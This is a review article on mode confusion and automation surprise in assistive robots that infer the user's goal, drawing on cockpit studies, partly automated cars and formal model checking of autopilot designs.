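# Mode confusion and automation surprise in assistive robots that infer the user's goal

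## How an assistive robot guesses a goal, and how its user loses track

Assistive robots help people with disabilities carry out everyday tasks such as eating, opening a door or crossing a room. Besides following the joystick, many of them estimate what the user is trying to do and add their own movement in that direction, usually without signaling that they are doing so. This makes the robots easier to drive, but it also introduces a problem that aviation researchers know from autopilots, in which the user loses track of what the automation is doing and can no longer predict the effect of the next command. Engineers disagree about the remedy. Some check designs against users' expectations, some try to make the robot's guesses more accurate and its help less obtrusive, some display the guess, some convey it through the robot's motion and force, and some leave the choice of goals and modes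 to the user.

### The machines and why they offer help

Wheelchair-mounted robot arms, such as the Manus and the Jaco, let people who cannot use their own arms reach for a cup or pour from a carton. Their users include people with spinal cord injuries, cerebral palsy, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. *Point and Go* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 17 million people in the United States have a disability that limits independent living and over 9 million have one that limits self-care. Far fewer people own a robot arm; *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) puts the number of Jaco users at a little over 150.

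Smart wheelchairs are powered wheelchairs with sensors and a computer between the joystick and the motors. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) analyses one such chair, Rolland, for the difficulty described above. A group at the University of Bremen built Rolland by adding a control computer, a ring of sonar sensors and a laser range finder to a commercial chair. Rolland brakes before a collision and steers around obstacles.

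A powered prosthetic limb often takes its commands from the electrical activity of the user's remaining muscles. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe muscle and brain signals as rich in information about what a person intends, but noisy and highly variable. A device controlled by such signals has to interpret them before it can move, so it has to do some guessing.

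The case for automatic help with robot arms starts from a shortage of controls. A gripper needs three numbers for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far its fingers are open. The arms have up to seven joints, but their users often have a joystick with only two or three axes. Most arms therefore divide control into modes. In one mode the joystick moves the gripper, in another it turns the wrist, and in a third it opens and closes the fingers. The user presses a button to change modes. A three-axis joystick needs three modes and a two-axis joystick needs four. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (2020) points out that the user of a one-dimensional interface must step through six modes just to position and orient the gripper.

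Herlant and colleagues interviewed three people who use a Jaco at home every day, and all three found it difficult to change modes. Remembering which mode the arm was in took a lot of concentration. Employees of Kinova, the manufacturer, told the researchers that forgetting it can be "a real nightmare". Simple tasks such as eating took so many movements that the users often gave up and relied on their caregivers. The researchers then timed six able-bodied people as they dialled 911, poured water and unscrewed a jar with a similar arm. Mode changes took 17.4 percent of the time, and half an hour of practice, with more than 100 switches on average, did not make the participants noticeably quicker at switching. Wang and colleagues counted about 11 mode switches per kitchen task among 11 non-disabled participants who used the standard scheme. These samples are small, and the timings come from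 people without disabilities, but the daily users also reported that switching was difficult.

If the controller could work out that the user wants the mug, it could line up the wrist and finish the approach, and much of the switching would disappear. There is some evidence from real homes that such help saves time. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes a study in which signals from the user's muscles drove a mobile robot. With automatic alignment switched on, completion times on a task with a cup fell by about 55 seconds per day and varied much less between attempts. The help saved the most time on tasks that spanned several rooms. When the user could watch the gripper from close by, working without the help was sometimes just as quick.

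These users want control as well as speed. People with spinal cord injuries who drive powered wheelchairs prefer to keep as much control as possible, according to a study cited in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*. The usual compromise is shared control, in which a person and an automatic controller drive the same machine at the same time. Many papers call this shared autonomy. Under traded control, either the user or the machine is in charge at any one time, and control passes between them through explicit handovers.

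### From joystick pushes to a belief

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user reaching for a tissue on a cluttered table with a cup nearby. The cup might be on the left and the tissues on the right. The robot can't directly observe what the user wants, so it has to work out the likely goal from the user's joystick movements, a process called goal inference.

The calculation begins with a list of candidate goals. The robot in *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) needs the possible goal locations before the interaction starts. The system in *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) finds the candidates with cameras and an object detector instead. Wang and colleagues object that the set of possible goals is hard to obtain in practice, which matters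 because the robot can never guess an object that is missing from the list. The robot assigns a probability to each goal on the list. Together, these probabilities add up to one and are called the robot's belief, b(g).

The robot also needs a model of how a person with each goal would steer. The common choice is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of a push rises exponentially with how well the push serves the goal: P(push | g) is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is the push's score for goal g. Liu and colleagues score a push by the distance it closes, minus a penalty for effort. The constant β sets how much weight each push carries. When β is zero, the modeled user pushes at random, and as β grows, the modeled user comes closer to never making a mistake.

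After each push, the robot uses Bayes' rule to combine the model with the belief. It multiplies the old b(g) by P(push | g) for each goal g, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the new b(g). Mullen and colleagues use only the human's commands in this step, because if they included the robot's assistance, the robot would count its own movement as evidence for its guess.

Suppose a push to the left has probability 0.6 if the user wants the mug and 0.4 if the user wants the tissues, and the belief starts at 0.5 for each. Every push left then multiplies the odds on the mug by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The belief in the mug is 0.6 after one push, 0.77 after three (odds of about 3.4 to 1), and 0.88 after five (about 7.6 to 1).

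Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, give two reasons for not settling on a goal after the first push. One movement can fit several goals: a push straight ahead, with the mug on one side and the tissues on the other, leaves the belief unchanged. Joystick input is also noisy, because people overshoot, correct themselves or move the stick in the wrong direction. A designer who wants a faster decision can raise β. Doubling it in the example squares the factor of 1.5 to 2.25, so three pushes bring the belief to 0.92 instead of 0.77. However, a single wrong push at the start then puts 0.69 on the wrong object instead of 0.6.

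Changing β does not reduce the number of pushes needed to reverse the robot's belief after a change of mind, because each push right cancels exactly one push left, however much weight a push carries. A user who has pushed left five times and then decides on the tissues needs five pushes to the right to return the belief to 0.5, and three more to bring it to 0.77 for the tissues. In practice the robot takes many readings a second (30 in Liu and colleagues' controller), so someone who has steered toward the mug for three seconds has to steer the other way for about three seconds before the robot is even undecided. Some of Herlant and colleagues' participants did change their minds, switching to a different grasp halfway through a movement. The experiments in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) include users who switch goals and users who dither between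 them, because both make a robot's predictions swing between certain and uncertain.

### One push, several results

The robot still has to turn its belief into movement. In the simplest arrangement it heads for the likeliest goal, though some controllers spread their help over all the likely goals and never settle on one. Its command then joins the user's in a weighted sum:

motion = (1 − α) × user's command + α × robot's command

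The blending weight α is the robot's share of the combined command. Mullen and colleagues set it to 0.4 so that the person's commands count for more than the robot's.

In this example, full speed is 1 and leftward motion is positive. The user pushes the joystick fully to the left. If the robot is heading for the mug, the arm moves at 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, or full speed. If it is heading for the tissues, the same push moves the arm at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, a fifth as fast.

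This makes a change of mind slower than the number of pushes suggests. While the robot still rates the mug as the more likely goal, each push toward the tissues moves the arm at a fifth of its normal speed, so it takes about five pushes to cover the distance that one would cover if the robot favoured the tissues. The user feels a sluggish arm and cannot tell that their own steering a few moments earlier caused it.

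Many systems also let α vary. In Belsare and colleagues' controller, it rises with the robot's confidence in its guess. Liu and colleagues raise it with both confidence and closeness to the goal, from 0.4 up to 0.8. If the robot's belief in the mug is 0.88 and the arm is close to it, their formula gives the robot a share of about 0.68. A user who pushes fully to the right then contributes only 0.32, and the arm moves left, against the push, at more than a third of full speed. In Liu and colleagues' system, when the user lets go of the joystick and it returns near its centre, the robot takes over completely and continues to whichever goal it has inferred.

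### Why a hidden belief works like a mode

A mode is a machine state that determines what a given user input does. On the Jaco, for example, the same tilt of the joystick moves the hand in translation mode and turns it in wrist mode. The human-factors researchers Degani, Kirlik and Shafto define a mode more broadly, as a system's manner of behaviour, and say that either a human or a machine can trigger a change of mode.

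The robot's belief fits these definitions, although nobody designed it as a mode. The same full push to the left can move the arm at full speed or a fifth of it, depending on that belief. Bredereke and Lankenau argue that a user knows a machine only from the outside, so two of its states are distinct only if the machine may behave differently from then on. A controller with 0.88 on the mug and one with 0.88 on the tissues meet that condition, even if the arm is in the same place and everything else the user can see is the same.

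A robot's belief about the user's goal can act like a mode, even though a belief varies continuously from 0 to 1 and a mode is one of a few separate states. If the controller acts on the likeliest goal, it has as many modes as candidate goals. With two goals, its behaviour switches when the belief crosses 0.5. The comparison is somewhat weaker for controllers that spread their help across goals, because their response to a push changes gradually as the belief changes.

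The robot's belief about the goal is also harder to follow than an ordinary mode. Users press the mode button on a Jaco on purpose, and a pattern of four lights shows the result. The web interface in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates* (2018) gives each mode its own graphics, such as a cursor shaped like two eyeballs while the user is directing the robot's gaze. Users don't select the belief with a button, and most systems have no indicator for it. An inferred-goal display is any picture, sound or touch signal that tells the user which goal the robot is acting on. Without one, the user may not know that the belief has shifted, because the shift depends on how the software interprets their steering. Such a shift is an indirect mode change, a change of mode that the user did not command. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998)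 describes these changes in aircraft, where the automation alters its own behaviour based on its interpretation of the pilot's inputs, its internal logic and the conditions it senses.

The robotic wheelchair Rolland infers the driver's goal from the joystick. When a doorpost stands in the chair's path, the software projects the curve that the joystick implies. If the curve passes the post on the doorway side, the software infers that the driver wants to go through; if it passes on the other side, the software infers that the driver does not. Near an obstacle, the chair switches to avoidance without any request from the driver and swings around it. Bredereke and Lankenau expected that most drivers would not notice the change, would hold the stick where it was, and would end up on the wrong track beyond the obstacle. The chair therefore steers back to its original heading after the detour,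 interpreting the unmoved stick in the frame of reference from before the manoeuvre. This removes the obvious surprise, but it also means that a stick pointing straight ahead means "go forward" at one moment and "return to the old heading" at the next.

To drive such a machine well, a person needs a good mental model of it, meaning an idea of how it behaves that lets them predict what it will do. Farhadi and colleagues want that model to cover the system's current status and its probable next actions, so that the user can tell when to step in. Mode confusion happens when the user acts on a wrong idea of which mode the machine is in. Bredereke and Lankenau define the term mathematically, and also describe it informally as observed behaviour that is out of sync with the user's mental model. A typical result, in the words of *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates*, is that "the correct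 command, given in the wrong mode, produces an undesired result". An automation surprise happens when the automation does something the user did not expect, or fails to do something the user expected.

Confusion tends to begin some time before surprise. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate this with a machine that has four modes and a user whose mental model has only three. The machine and the mental model diverge at the second input, but the user notices nothing wrong until the fourth, when the machine's response first differs from the user's prediction. An assistive arm's wrong guess about the user's goal can go unnoticed in the same way, for as long as the arm's movement would suit both the guessed object and the intended one.

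### Two everyday failures

In the less harmful of the two failures that Liu and colleagues describe, the user keeps steering after the robot has correctly inferred the goal. The robot could finish reaching for the tissues alone, but motion toward the tissues is, for a while, also motion toward the cup, so the user cannot tell that the robot has the right goal and keeps pushing. Mullen and colleagues give the example of someone guiding an arm as it puts a coffee cup away on a lower shelf. This person would like to know when they have given enough guidance, so they can turn to something else, but without feedback they have to watch the robot through the whole task. Nothing unexpected happens, so there is no automation surprise, but the user is still wrong about the machine's state. As a result, they do work the robot could have done, which is especially hard on people with motor impairments.

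The other failure is that the user notices too late that the robot has *not* understood. Suppose the user wants the tissues but the arm heads for the cup. Its first movements look right because they would also suit the tissues, so the user can see the mistake only when the two paths diverge. By then the arm is closer to the wrong object, and the user's steering may have done little to correct the robot's guess because it suited both objects. If the controller gives the robot more authority near its goal, this is also where the user's corrections have the least effect.

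Belsare and colleagues note that users usually cannot observe a robot's belief about their goal, so they have to guess whether to correct it. Letting go of the joystick is right only if the robot has inferred the right goal. Steering constantly is more cautious, but it loses much of the benefit of shared control.

Liu and colleagues measured how well users can tell which goal a robot has inferred. Twenty people steered a dot across a screen toward one of two targets with ordinary shared-control assistance, and halfway through, the program paused to ask which goal the robot had inferred. They answered correctly in 54 percent of trials, when guessing would have given 50 percent, and thought the robot had understood them in only 38 percent. The targets lay close together and in almost the same direction from the start, and two objects at opposite ends of a table would surely have produced better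 scores. Still, the result shows that users learn next to nothing about the inferred goal from ordinary assistance when the candidate goals lie roughly in line, which must happen fairly often on a crowded kitchen table. Liu and colleagues propose legible motion, which is shaped so that a watcher can tell early which goal it is heading for.

Newer inference methods still infer the wrong goal. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), 12 people shared control of a robot arm with several systems, two of which used a large language model to infer the goal in real time. One of the two, CASPER, often inferred the wrong task, and participants had to override it until it inferred the right one.

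## What cockpit studies found about losing track of automation

Airliners gained computerised cockpits in the 1980s, and their pilots soon described problems that had little to do with broken equipment. Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in 1986 and 1987, found that crews kept asking three questions about the automation: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Among pilots with more than a year on the aircraft, about 55 percent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand.

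Two researchers at Ohio State University looked for the incidents behind these ratings, since ratings alone do not show what happened. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report a survey, training observations and a simulator experiment. Their 1997 handbook chapter with Charles Billings is titled "Automation Surprises", a term that researchers on cars and robots now use too.

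The studies examined the flight management system, a computer that can steer an airliner from takeoff to landing. Pilots type a route with speeds and altitudes on a keyboard and activate a mode that follows it. For quick changes, they dial a single target, such as a new altitude, into a separate panel and activate a simpler mode. Abbreviations on the main flight display show which modes are active. The 737-300 that Sarter and Woods studied offered at least five ways to change altitude. Its automation also changed modes without a command, for example when the plane reached a target altitude or its airspeed left the safe range.

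### What the pilots missed

Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Pilots who had incidents to report were probably more likely to reply, so their accounts are more useful than the percentages. In 28 reports, a mode change that nobody had commanded surprised the pilot. Typically, the pilot had selected a fixed rate of climb or descent, the airspeed drifted out of range, and the system switched to another mode with a very different rate.

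Other surprises came when the aircraft did nothing. One crew had entered a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet and forgot to change it when a controller held them at 29,000. When the descent should have begun, the aircraft stayed level, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots while the pilots worked out why. When they finally got it to descend, the computer took it down at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which caused an air traffic control alert.

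Sarter also watched ten crews learn to fly the aircraft. They picked up the standard procedures quickly, and their later difficulties came from situations the procedures did not cover. A pilot might correctly describe how the automatic throttles behave during takeoff but fail to use that knowledge when asked about a takeoff that goes wrong, a problem psychologists call inert knowledge.

In the experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had flown the aircraft on regular routes for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training on it. An instructor acted as the second pilot and as air traffic control. The researchers planned the flight around problems found in the earlier studies and questioned the pilots during its quiet stretches.

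Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. The pilots did much worse in unusual situations. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort it at 40 knots. Below 64 knots the automatic throttles keep driving the levers toward takeoff power, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect the automation, or the levers will move forward again. Sixteen pilots left this step out. Three of them remembered it when asked directly, and one of the four who had included it did not know what it was for. The pilots only described what they would do, and some argued afterwards that in a real takeoff they would have held the levers back. Sarter and Woods doubted this, since a pilot who does not expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them.

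Late in the flight, the pilots had to say how they would leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid other traffic. Three knew all three ways and seven knew none. The researchers then cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The only sign of this on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

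At least once, seven pilots entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would fly to it, and they were surprised when nothing happened. Sarter and Woods point out that a human colleague would have understood from the entry alone that the pilot wanted the aircraft to go there. After the flight, one pilot remarked, "I never knew that I did not know this."

The same two researchers later collected accounts of automation surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority than the 737's. They wanted to know whether the difficulties were limited to one generation of designs, and they also asked the pilots how they monitored the automation.

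### An overshoot and two crashes

One well-known automation surprise happened in a simulator of the MD-88, an older airliner. In the version usually retold, a controller cleared the crew to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain dialled in 5,000, which armed the autopilot to level off there. As the aircraft got close, the autopilot switched by itself to capture mode, which gradually ends the climb. Almost at the same moment, the captain turned a wheel to change the rate of climb. In capture mode, that input cancels the capture, so the autopilot went back to holding a rate of climb with nothing armed to stop it. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute and levelled off some 500 feet too high, after the captain stepped in. The captain first thought, wrongly, that the altitude had never armed.

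Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe later tested how well pilots understand a closely related case in a questionnaire study, *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. In their scenario, an aircraft has begun to capture an altitude when the controller assigns a lower one. The pilot dials in the new altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and does not level off, because the autopilot does not respond to a new altitude while it is in capture mode. Of the 89 pilots who read this scenario, 49 percent gave only adequate explanations and 42 percent gave none. The height at which capture begins varies between flights with the aircraft's energy, and the crew cannot set it, so it is hard to learn from experience when to touch the controls.

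The other two cases ended in crashes, and both involved the A320. Sarter and Woods describe a cockpit of that period in which pilots set the descent in a single window, either as a vertical speed in feet per minute or as an angle in degrees. The active mode determines whether the number means a speed or an angle, and a descent of 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same in the window as a descent of 2.5 degrees.

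On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 approaching Strasbourg flew into Mont Sainte-Odile. According to the usual reconstruction, the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and entered the digits for it, but the autopilot was in vertical speed mode and descended at 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of about 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is roughly 850 feet a minute, so the aircraft would have been descending almost four times as fast as intended. Investigators considered this explanation likely but could not prove it. If it is right, the pilots misunderstood what the digits meant in the current mode, rather than missing a mode change that the automation had made on its own.

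At Bangalore in 1990, by contrast, a mode did change without the pilot's knowledge. An A320 close to landing entered a mode called open descent, in which the engines go to idle, the aircraft holds its speed by lowering its nose, and the automation ignores any altitude limits entered earlier. One of the three ways to activate this mode was indirect. If the aircraft was already levelling off toward its target altitude, dialling in a lower altitude activated open descent. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did this without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its target. The crew discovered the problem about ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

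### How common surprises are

Crashes like these are rare, and Woods and Sarter say that most breakdowns between crews and automation have no serious consequences. Most pilots who answered the surveys had experienced automation surprises, but the surveys give no rate per flight.

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, examined 558 automation-related reports that US airline crews filed with the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 2012. In 234 of them, or 42 percent, the automation had done something the crew did not expect. Filing is voluntary, so this figure does not show how often surprises happen in flight. Some of the surprises were autopilot disconnections or blank screens, and only ten were unexpected mode changes as such. Far more often, the crew found the aircraft off its course, altitude or descent path.

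Fifty-five percent of the surprises came during arrival and approach, when crews are busiest, and 13 percent came during cruise. Of those whose origin Trippe and Mauro could determine, two-thirds involved a mistake by the pilots in operating the automation. But about half of those mistakes happened while the pilots were trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and another fifth while they were dealing with faulty equipment.

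### Why pilots lose track

Researchers have blamed pilots' confusion about automation on weak feedback, gaps in pilots' knowledge, the automation's design and the way pilots direct their attention. These explanations overlap but imply different remedies.

Weak feedback may be why pilots lose track of automation, since the information they need is available but hard to use. Sarter and Woods note that a pilot has to combine mode abbreviations, dialled targets and keyboard pages from several parts of the cockpit to work out what the automation will do next. The slow reactions to the vanished glideslope symbols support this explanation, as do the incident reports. In 149 of the 234 surprises that Trippe and Mauro studied, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. Woods and Sarter had already observed that crews usually discover a misunderstanding from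 the aircraft's movement and seldom from the displays. However, a pilot can miss a good display, so these findings do not prove that the display was at fault.

There is also strong evidence that pilots' mental models have gaps. Mauro and colleagues analysed questionnaires from 178 airline pilots, who each explained some of five surprises in which the automation was working properly. In the easiest scenario, the aircraft turned too late to line up with the runway, a mistake a pilot could also make flying by hand. For this scenario, 83 percent gave explanations that were all adequate. The figure was 29 percent for a late change of runway and 21 percent for a programmed descent that missed its altitude limits. Neither flying experience nor the source of a pilot's automation training predicted the scores. Yet fewer than 5 percent of the pilots rated their knowledge of automation as small. Pilots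 did worst on two scenarios that depend on data and calculations the cockpit does not show clearly, as one would expect if they learn mainly from what they can see.

More training cannot help much if the machine behaves in ways that no mental model could predict. The airline Sarter and Woods surveyed was using three versions of the flight management software at once, and they required different formats for the same entry. A pilot who had learned one version perfectly would still have used the wrong format on the others. Pilots sent in 54 reports about rejected entries.

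Barshi, Degani and colleagues examine a more serious example, the Boeing 737 MAX's trim system, in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*. The system tilts part of the tail to push the nose up or down. If the autopilot pushed the nose down by mistake, the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the control column. Another system, MCAS, also pushed the nose down, to make the MAX handle like the earlier 737. Pilots pull back when MCAS is meant to work, so the designers disabled this cut-off while MCAS was active. Pulling back would therefore stop the movement if the autopilot caused it but not if MCAS did, and the pilot had no way to tell which was responsible. The behaviour looked random to pilots, although the designers could predict it completely.

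The crew of Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, did not know that MCAS existed. As the aircraft left the ground, a faulty sensor set off the captain's stall warning, which shook the control column throughout the flight. The crew then retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS. The captain used a thumb switch to undo its nose-down movements 21 times, without mentioning it, and then handed control to the first officer. The first officer countered the next ones too weakly, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

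Barshi and colleagues attribute this only partly to the trim logic. They also describe false alarms, stress and a checklist that the crew apparently never finished. Ignorance of MCAS cannot fully explain it either, because the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in 2019, had supposedly been told about the system. Barshi and colleagues suggest several fixes, including a conspicuous signal that shows which mode is active. This signal would make the same trim logic predictable. Whether any mental model can fit a machine therefore depends partly on what the machine shows its user, and the bad-design and weak-feedback explanations overlap. Researchers have also formally checked autopilot logic for such traps.

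The last explanation is that pilots do not watch the mode display all the time. Sarter and Woods think pilots predict when a mode will change and look at the display then, which works well until a mode changes unexpectedly. The best illustration is Bangalore, where the pilot apparently had no reason to think that dialling in an altitude would change the mode, and so may not have checked. This evidence is limited because it reconstructs a pilot's thinking after a crash, and Sarter and Woods themselves write "may". But the explanation is plausible, and it poses a problem for designers, because a quiet indicator mostly helps people who already suspect that something has changed.

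Each problem can also make the others worse. Poor feedback keeps pilots from discovering what they have misunderstood, and pilots who misunderstand the automation look at the wrong moment. Woods and Sarter expect the most surprises when the machine acts without a command, its user doesn't fully understand it, and its feedback is weak. None of the cockpit studies varied one factor while holding the others constant, so they cannot show which matters most.

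### The same trouble in cars

Partly automated cars have brought mode confusion to people with far less training than pilots. Engineers grade driving automation by level. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may do something else but must take over when the car signals. Many new cars offer several levels on one trip.

Some drivers do not know which driver-assistance features their car has. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 US owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these owners, 17 percent believed their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29 percent believed it had no lane keeping.

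*Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the Dutch research institute TNO drove a BMW 740d on German roads to look for mode confusion. In one episode, a driver switched on the Level 3 mode in slow traffic. Seconds later the traffic sped up and the car signalled that the driver should take over. The driver saw the gap ahead widen and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but nothing happened because the driver was touching the wheel without gripping it. In this mode the accelerator works only when the driver holds the wheel, as the UN regulation for such systems requires. Another difficulty arose because the researchers had concluded from the owner's manual that the car would switch to hands-off driving automatically, when in fact it did so only when the driver let go of the wheel. These are single episodes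 from a small test, so they don't show how often ordinary drivers get confused.

Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, had 16 people drive on a highway near Gothenburg in a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated Level 3. Participants switched off Level 2 by accident, were unsure which mode the car was in after leaving Level 3, and sometimes misjudged the current mode.

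Car research also gives some evidence that a clearer display would not be enough to solve the problem. Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, found the same sorts of errors with both of the displays they tried, and traced many of them to what drivers already believed about the system. *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers understanding* describes an online survey in which 1,080 people with experience of Level 2 driving judged 45 different displays. The designs of the cruise-control and lane-keeping symbols made no significant difference to whether people understood who was responsible for speed and steering. However, looking at pictures of a dashboard is not the same as driving, and some other design might do better.

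### From cockpits to assistive robots

Research on mode displays has mostly been about aircraft and cars. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews 103 papers, of which 45 concern aviation, 42 automated driving and only 16 human-robot interaction. The robot interfaces it describes mostly use words such as "supervised" and "autonomous", which indicate how much the robot is doing alone but not, for example, whether its arm is heading for the cup or the tissues.

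Pilots are trained, choose most of the modes themselves, and have a display that shows the active one, advantages that most users of assistive robots lack. Pilots still lose track, mostly when the automation changes something on its own. A robot that infers the user's goal makes such changes constantly and usually doesn't display them. The cockpit findings on uncommanded changes and weak feedback should therefore apply to these robots, and probably understate the problem.

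Training would help robot users less than it helps pilots. An autopilot follows fixed rules, so a pilot who knows them and the state of the aircraft can work out what it will do next. A robot's estimate of the user's goal changes with every push of the joystick, and even a user who knew the formula could not calculate the result while reaching for a cup. Users will often have to rely on a rough idea, such as "it goes where I have been pushing lately".

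The workload findings also seem to carry over to assistive robots. Wiener used the term "clumsy automation" for systems that help when there is little to do and add work when there is a lot. Automation surprises on aircraft cluster around the approach to landing. The hard part for a robot arm is the last few centimetres, where some controllers also give the robot its largest share of the command.

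Pilots also have other people watching. In the reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed, air traffic controllers noticed 63 percent of the course deviations before the crew did. A person using a robotic arm at home may have a caregiver in the next room or may be alone.

The robot user is better off in other ways. The Strasbourg crew could not see the mountain, and ten seconds were not enough at Bangalore. A robot arm moves slowly, right in front of its user, who can often let go of the joystick or push the other way before anything breaks. Pilots mostly discover surprises from the aircraft's behavior, often too late, but a robot's behavior can alert its user in time. This advantage is smaller for a wheelchair near a staircase or a feeding arm close to the face. It also depends on the user being able to tell the goal from the movement, which Liu and colleagues' experiment showed may not be possible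 when the objects are close together.

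## Checking the design against what the user expects

The 737 MAX's trim logic responded to the same pull on the control column in two ways, and pilots could not see which to expect. An engineer could in principle have found this on paper by comparing what the system did with what the pilot could know about it. Several computer scientists and human-factors researchers think most mode confusion is a design fault of this kind, and that designers can search for it with a computer before anyone uses the machine.

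### Blaming the design

Rushby (2001) makes the boldest version of the claim in *Modeling the Human in Human Factors*, arguing that most surprises in the published reports came from automation so poorly designed that "no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than from one operator's peculiar wrong idea. If so, engineers can skip the hardest part of the problem, which is finding out what a particular user believes. They need only a reasonable guess at what a sensible person would expect, based on the manual, the visible switches and lamps, and the assumption that the machine follows fairly simple rules.

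Rushby and colleagues checked the autopilots of the MD-88, the A320 and the 737 against plausible mental models of how they behave. Each check led them to scenarios that pilots had already reported. In all three cases, the surprise arose because the autopilot's behaviour depended on changes of state that the cockpit did not show. The trials are weaker evidence for the method because the researchers knew about the surprises beforehand. Rushby describes finding unknown flaws in new designs as the next step.

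The alternative is to put test pilots in a simulator. Their expectations are more realistic than any an engineer can write down, but they can fly only a small fraction of the possible situations. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, draws on experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, where a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. Rushby wants to use both methods, starting with the search because it takes little effort.

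Nancy Leveson's group at MIT started from a list of design features that tend to confuse people. *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, by Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues, gives the list's six headings: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. The researchers looked for such features in a model of a flight computer, which they had based on the MD-11 pilot's guide, inventing the details they did not know.

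Rodriguez and colleagues give an example of an indirect mode change. During part of the descent, the pilot has to keep the speed down with the speed brakes. If the aircraft is still too fast 750 feet above the altitude where a speed limit begins, the computer stops the descent by itself, then resumes it once the speed is three knots below the limit. A message about the speed limit appears and later disappears, but the mode display never changes. They suggest adding alerts for "stop descent" and "begin descent", which would make the mode change easier to notice but would not remove it.

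The same descent also contains an inconsistency. The pilot must act on a message to add drag but doesn't have to act on the matching message to reduce drag, because the computer adds thrust if the speed keeps falling. The problem is easy to spot because it makes the diagram of the pilot's tasks asymmetric.

Leveson's group had learned from an earlier study of the MD-88 that to find such errors they needed both a specification of the software and a simple model of what the operator thinks the software does.

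### Running two machines side by side

Both models can take the form of a state machine, which is a list of states with rules that give the next state and the output for each input. *Avoiding Mode Confusion in Service Robots* (Lankenau, 2001) models a cordless phone this way. If the phone rings in the user's hand, pressing a button answers the call. If it rings in its cradle, lifting it answers the call, and pressing the button then hangs up. A user who expects to press the button to answer every call will therefore hang up on the caller when the phone rings in its cradle.

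An example from Bredereke and Lankenau shows why trial and error can miss a mismatch between a machine and the user's model of it. The machine has four states, but its user believes it has three. It accepts two inputs, a and b. When the user enters a four times, every output is as expected. When the user enters a, b, a, a, the third output still matches, but the fourth is wrong. The user thinks b has the same effect as a when entered second, but it takes the machine to the state missing from the user's model. A tester who tried only a would find nothing wrong, and a user who complained would probably blame the fourth input instead of the second.

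A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach, so it doesn't depend on luck to find such sequences. Rushby applies one to the MD-88's altitude overshoot. The machine's half of the model records which of four climb modes is active and whether the altitude capture is armed. The pilot's half records only whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Rushby requires that, in every state, the pilot expects this exactly when the capture is armed or the aircraft is already levelling off.

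The program found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz PC. In the violation, the pilot arms the altitude capture, the aircraft nears the target altitude, and the pilot then selects a vertical speed. The pilot still expects the aircraft to level off, but it will keep climbing.

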